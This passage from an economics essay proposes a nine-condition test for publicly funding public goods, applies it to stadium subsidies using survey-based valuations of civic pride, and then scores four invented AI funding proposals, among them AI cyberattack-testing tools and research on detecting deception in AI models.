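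The drawback is that a project's classification would then depend on its cost. A radio station worth 200 to its listeners would be a public good at a cost of 150, but not if more expensive steel raised the cost to 210, even though the signal would reach the same people. The label also wouldn't show why a project failed the test. If people will pay for access, somebody can sell it, whereas a project that costs too much has to be made cheaper or dropped. The two reasons also require different evidence. Engineers and lawyers can judge whether exclusion is practical, but judging value takes surveys or records of people's behavior.

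The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another definition, proposed by the philosopher Angela Kallhoff. Everyone who benefits must have access to the same amount and kind of benefit, and no entry rule may limit it to a defined group. A lighthouse qualifies even though only people with boats can use it. Published AI research also qualifies, since readers need training but no rule keeps anyone out. However, a funder also needs to know whether a supplier could exclude people in the future. A company that gives its chatbot away this year may meet Kallhoff's conditions and still start charging next year.

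It is therefore safer to leave the economists' definition alone and put value into the test for funding.

### Nine conditions for public money

| Condition | What the applicant has to show | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named output | Exactly what the money will produce | Funding salaries and computers because a whole field sounds important |
| Public character | The output is non-rival, and charging for it is impractical | Buying people things they could buy themselves |
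| Shortfall | Other funders would supply too little of it | Paying for work that would happen anyway |
| Total value | Everyone's willingness to pay, minus what opponents would pay to stop it, exceeds the full cost | Approving a project because a majority gains a little |
| Informed price | People gave their valuations knowing the cost, the likely effect and other uses of the money | Mistaking approval for willingness to pay |
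| Limited moral wishes | The case does not rest mainly on people's wishes about things that don't affect them | Turning every admired cause into a public good |
| Best means | A public programme would probably do better than private giving, liability, a levy or a safety rule | Comparing a real market with an ideal government |
| Publication | Everyone can use the results, unless disclosure is dangerous | Paying for a public good and getting a private one |
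| End date | The money stops on a set date unless outside reviewers recommend renewal | Keeping a failed programme alive for the sake of its staff |

A project that clearly fails any condition does not qualify as a public good that deserves funding. If the test added up points instead, a project's popularity could make up for its being excludable. If evidence on a condition is missing, a funder can make a small first grant and spend part of it on finding out whether the project meets that condition.

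When money is short, narrowly passing the value condition is not enough. Johnson, Groothuis and Whitehead (2001) note in *The Value of Public Goods Generated by a Major League Sports Team* that governments typically have more projects that pass a cost-benefit test than they can afford. If three projects cost 100 each and are worth 110, 130 and 180, a government with only 100 to spend should choose the one worth 180. This is also a reason to count benefits cautiously.

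The information condition applies before people answer. If someone wrongly believes her country faces no external threat, researchers can tell her the facts before asking what defence is worth to her, but they should not adjust her figure afterwards.

Any limit on moral wishes is partly arbitrary. One possible rule is to subtract opponents' wishes from supporters' and count what remains only up to half of the project's cost. Suppose a flood-warning system costs 100, and people would pay 70 for their own protection and another 80 for the sake of future generations. The rule counts 50 of that 80, so the total is 120 and the system passes. A statue that costs 100, protects nobody and is worth 300 to its admirers would fail, because only 50 of the 300 would count.

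A drawback of this rule is that animal welfare programmes would fail it however many people wanted them. Poverty relief would fail too if it were judged only by what taxpayers would pay to see it happen, though it also has a strong justification on grounds of justice, whether or not it is a public good. But anyone who accepts Friedman's argument that relief benefits every taxpayer distressed by poverty will think the limit too low. A government could raise the limit where a careful survey had measured both support and opposition.

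Somebody with no stake in the product should have the final say on whether to keep a result secret, because a grant-holder might call it dangerous mainly to keep a commercial lead.

The end date should depend on the work. Three years may be enough to build a testing tool, but a new field of research may need ten, with reviews along the way.

### Would the test reject defence or basic science?

Applied literally, the conditions would rule out national defence. Nobody can say exactly what an army produces in a peaceful year. An army cannot publish its plans, and announcing when it would disband might invite an attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it may be extraordinarily difficult to assess what defence or basic research is worth to an individual.

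Most of these problems disappear if the government applies the test to proposed additions to what it already funds. A legislature often decides whether to buy another ship, which has a price, a purpose and a delivery date, but rarely whether to have an army at all. The exception for dangerous disclosures covers military secrets, and the end date can apply to individual programmes.

An analyst can value defence as a whole with a break-even calculation. Suppose that defence costs 2% of national income a year, and that without it the country would face a 5% annual chance of an invasion costing half a year's income. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50% = 2.5% of income, which is more than defence costs, so defence is worth having. If the chance of invasion were 3%, the expected loss would be only 1.5% and defence would fail the test. The answer depends on judging how likely a rare event is, as it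 does for AI catastrophes, but historians can at least count past invasions.

Researchers in basic science can name their question, their methods and the date by which they will publish, but they can't name a discovery before they make it. The value condition therefore has to apply to a group of projects. If 20 projects cost 10 each and only one succeeds, but its result is worth 400, the group is worth twice its cost. The government also has evidence from earlier programmes, such as studies that linked American research grants to later patents and productivity.

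Supporters of AI safety research could ask for the same allowance, though their field has a much shorter record. They could also abuse it by hiding weak projects in a group with a strong one. A funder can reduce that risk by deciding which projects are in the group before any results arrive, and by requiring a reason for including each one.

### Civic pride as a public good

Sports stadiums are a good test of these conditions because governments have spent heavily on them and researchers have surveyed residents about how much they value the teams. *Public policy toward professional sports stadiums* (Bradbury, Coates and Humphreys, 2023) reports that state and local governments have committed $19 billion to new major-league venues in the United States and Canada since 2000, or about $330 million per venue.

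Supporters often promise economic growth, but economists have found little or none. Most fans live nearby and would otherwise have spent the money on other local entertainment. Supporters also claim that a team produces civic pride. A resident can read about the team, argue about it at work and join a victory parade without buying a ticket, and her pride does not reduce her neighbours'. Civic pride is therefore non-rival and non-excludable, although a seat at the game is a private good.

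Pittsburgh's ice hockey team, the Penguins, declared bankruptcy in 1998. A judge barred its owners from discussing a sale to anyone who would move the team out of the city. In February 2000, Johnson and colleagues posted a survey to 900 households in the area to find out what keeping the team was worth to them. The survey described a plan in which the city would buy the team so that it would never leave, and each household would pay an extra $1, $5, $10 or $25 a year in city taxes. Of the respondents, 38% said they would pay the amount they were shown, 49% said they would not, and 13% didn't know.

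Johnson and colleagues then asked for the most each household would pay, and 48.5% answered zero, so a slim majority would have paid something. If a public good were anything most people would pay for, the team would count as one at a low enough price.

Johnson and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the value of attending games from the value of everything else. They estimated that the average household would pay $5.57 a year, with $1.49 for attending and $4.08 for the public good. Across roughly 950,000 households, the public good is worth about $3.9 million a year. Because the plan would keep the team in the city permanently, they divided the yearly value by a discount rate of 8%, which gives a total of about $48.3 million.

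That figure is based on the assumption that households that ignored the survey valued the team as much as those that replied. Only 35.6% of the households that received the survey returned it. If the rest placed no value on the team, the total falls to $17.2 million. A new arena typically cost between $180 million and $220 million at the time.

The discount rate matters a good deal here. At 2%, the higher estimate would be about $193 million, enough to pay for a cheap arena. But that figure assumes the benefits last forever, and Bradbury and colleagues report that venues now host major-league teams for only about 30 years. Over 30 years, civic pride worth $3.9 million a year comes to about $116 million, even without discounting.

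Some features of the survey probably made the estimates too high. The payment was hypothetical, and respondents couldn't answer below zero, so anyone who would have paid to be rid of the crowds counted as indifferent. On the other hand, this was one small survey in one city, and hockey is the least popular of the four major American team sports.

### Stadiums in other cities

Bradbury and colleagues collected seven estimates of the value that residents place on a team apart from attending its games. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

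| Place and sport | Value apart from attendance | Construction cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, hockey | 33 | 254 | 13% |
| Jacksonville, American football | 37 | 171 | 21% |
| Jacksonville, basketball (proposed) | 23 | 216 | 11% |
| Portland, baseball (proposed) | 74 | 350 | 21% |
| Indiana, American football | 75 | 821 | 9% |
| Calgary, hockey | 26 | 194 | 13% |
| Edmonton, hockey | 26 | 555 | 5% |

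The figure for Pittsburgh is the midpoint of the two estimates by Johnson and colleagues. On average, the benefit covers 13% of the construction cost and 16% of the public contribution. The Portland estimate comes from Santo's *Beyond the economic catalyst debate* (2007), which also found that most of the expected benefit came from public goods and externalities, not attendance. Groothuis, Johnson and Whitehead (2004), in *Public Funding of Professional Sports Stadiums*, reported that no published study had yet found a stadium where the public goods alone could justify building it with public money.

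Stadiums therefore meet the condition on public character, at least for civic pride, but fail the one on total value. A smaller subsidy could still pass. Bradbury and colleagues suggest that any public contribution should be in the tens, not hundreds, of millions of dollars.

Even a small subsidy has to meet the shortfall condition. If a team would stay without a new arena, the subsidy buys no additional pride. Bradbury and colleagues found that public money covered 5% or less of the reported cost for 25 of the 98 current or planned venues opening in 1990 or later. This shows that some teams can pay for their own venues, but it overstates how many do, because reported costs often leave out land, roads and tax breaks. Gillette Stadium near Boston is among the 25, yet the state spent $70 million on infrastructure around it.

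The stadium debate also shows why people need to know the price. When Nashville proposed a new football stadium, its main newspaper repeated a supporter's claim that the financing needed no taxpayer investment. The city's share was $760 million, or about $2,600 per household. Bradbury and colleagues also cite research in which voters viewed stadium subsidies more favourably when told that the stadiums would stimulate economic growth, the benefit with the least evidence.

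Outside review matters because supporters usually commission their own forecasts. Bradbury and colleagues say that economists who examine these forecasts consistently find basic errors, such as counting costs as benefits. A review would have little value if the team chose and paid the reviewer.

Not all economists accept a general verdict against subsidies. Tuohey (2026), in *The stadium subsidy debate is over and economists have moved on*, describes a recent exchange. Johnson, Fort and Rosentraub argued in 2025 that critics had overstated the consensus and that governments should weigh each project separately. Bradbury and Humphreys replied that the evidence doesn't support judging each project afresh, and that supporters of a subsidy should have to prove their case. Tuohey sides with Bradbury and Humphreys, but he works for a group that promotes free-market policies for cities. The two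 positions are partly compatible, because a government can examine each stadium separately and still presume, given the record, that the next one will fail. None of the seven estimates comes close to covering the full cost of a venue.

Subsidies for large sporting events may not even be popular. Groothuis and Rotthoff (2016) surveyed Americans about events such as the Super Bowl and the Winter Olympics, and found that the public shared economists' doubts about subsidising them. Well-organised supporters can apparently win public money without majority approval, so the test has to be as strict for projects with powerful supporters as for popular ones.

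### Four AI proposals

The following proposals are invented, but each resembles something a government might receive:

- A public institute asks for $5 million over three years to build and publish software for testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks. It would keep only the most dangerous test questions private.
- Several university teams ask for $10 million over five years to study how to detect deception in AI models, and promise to publish their results.
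- A company asks for $10 million over two years to stop its customer-service chatbot from giving false answers. It would keep the method to itself.
- A government department asks for $500 million to build a national AI model that it calls "safe". In a poll that mentioned no cost, 70% of people approved.

In the table, "terms" marks a judgement that follows from the proposal itself, "evidence" marks one based on research or observed behaviour, and "assumed" marks one based mainly on reasoning.

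| Condition | Open testing tools | Basic alignment research | One company's product | National model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named output | Pass (terms) | Pass (terms) | Pass (terms) | Fail (terms) |
| Public character | Pass (evidence) | Pass (evidence) | Fail (evidence) | Fail (evidence) |
| Shortfall | Likely (assumed) | Uncertain (assumed) | Fail (evidence) | Fail (evidence) |
| Total value | Likely (assumed) | Uncertain (assumed) | Likely (assumed) | Uncertain (assumed) |
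| Informed price | Missing | Missing | Likely (assumed) | Missing |
| Limited moral wishes | Likely (assumed) | Likely (assumed) | Pass (terms) | Uncertain (assumed) |
| Best means | Likely (assumed) | Likely (assumed) | Fail (assumed) | Uncertain (assumed) |
| Publication | Pass (terms) | Pass (terms) | Fail (terms) | Uncertain (terms) |
| End date | Pass (terms) | Pass (terms) | Pass (terms) | Fail (terms) |

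The testing tools have the strongest case. Anyone can copy published software, and the British institute has found real faults through such work. The programme costs $6.25 million after adding 25% for the damage done by taxes. We have to assume that finding faults prevents serious attacks, but if AI-assisted cyberattacks cost the country $20 billion a year, the tools would pay for themselves by preventing only one part in 3,200 of one year's damage.

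The shortfall is less certain, because the argument for it is mainly theoretical. Before paying, the government should check whether a foundation already plans to fund the same tools. It should also consider a levy on developers, at least for the cost of running the tests once the tools exist.

Basic alignment research is just as public, but its value is harder to establish. With the same allowance for taxes, the programme costs $12.5 million, so if a life is valued at $10 million, it has to prevent 1.25 deaths on average to break even. Nobody has measured how many deaths the research would prevent, or how many it might cause by making AI systems more capable.

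The shortfall is uncertain because private donors have sharply increased their spending on AI safety, and nobody knows how much of it will reach this kind of research. These doubts are a reason to start with only part of the $10 million. The first grants could pay for blind trials on models trained to deceive. The government could then release the rest if the methods worked and other funders had not already covered the shortfall.

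The company's proposal fails the test even though it may be worth more than it costs. If five million customers would each pay $3 for more accurate answers, the improvement is worth $15 million to them. The company can collect much of that money through its prices, so a $10 million grant would mostly benefit its owners. Developers already compete to reduce false answers, which is evidence that this work is not underfunded. If the company promised to publish a general method, the government would have to judge that method separately, but the company would still have a commercial incentive to develop it.

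The national model is the clearest example of a misleading label. "Safe" could mean that the model refuses to help criminals, that it protects users' data, or only that a domestic organisation runs it. The department can require an account to use it, and computing power spent on one person's request is not available for another's. Companies already sell similar services. Blomquist and colleagues mention a view that AI technologies are themselves global public goods, but add that American restrictions on technology transfer in January 2025 may challenge this view because these create ways to exclude other countries.

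The department could make the model itself non-rival and non-excludable by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone could then copy the model, but they could also alter it and remove its safeguards, so the department would find it harder to justify calling it "safe".

Some of the 70% may approve because they would be proud of a national model. That pride would be a public good, like civic pride in a hockey team. If it were worth 13% of the cost, the average in the stadium studies, it would justify about $65 million of the $500 million. The 13% comes from sport and may be quite wrong for AI, but a survey asking people whether they would pay a stated tax for the model could replace it. The department might have a better case if it feared that foreign suppliers would cut off access to their models. It would then have to name protection against a cutoff as the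 output, and show that building a model was a better way to get it than keeping contracts with several suppliers.
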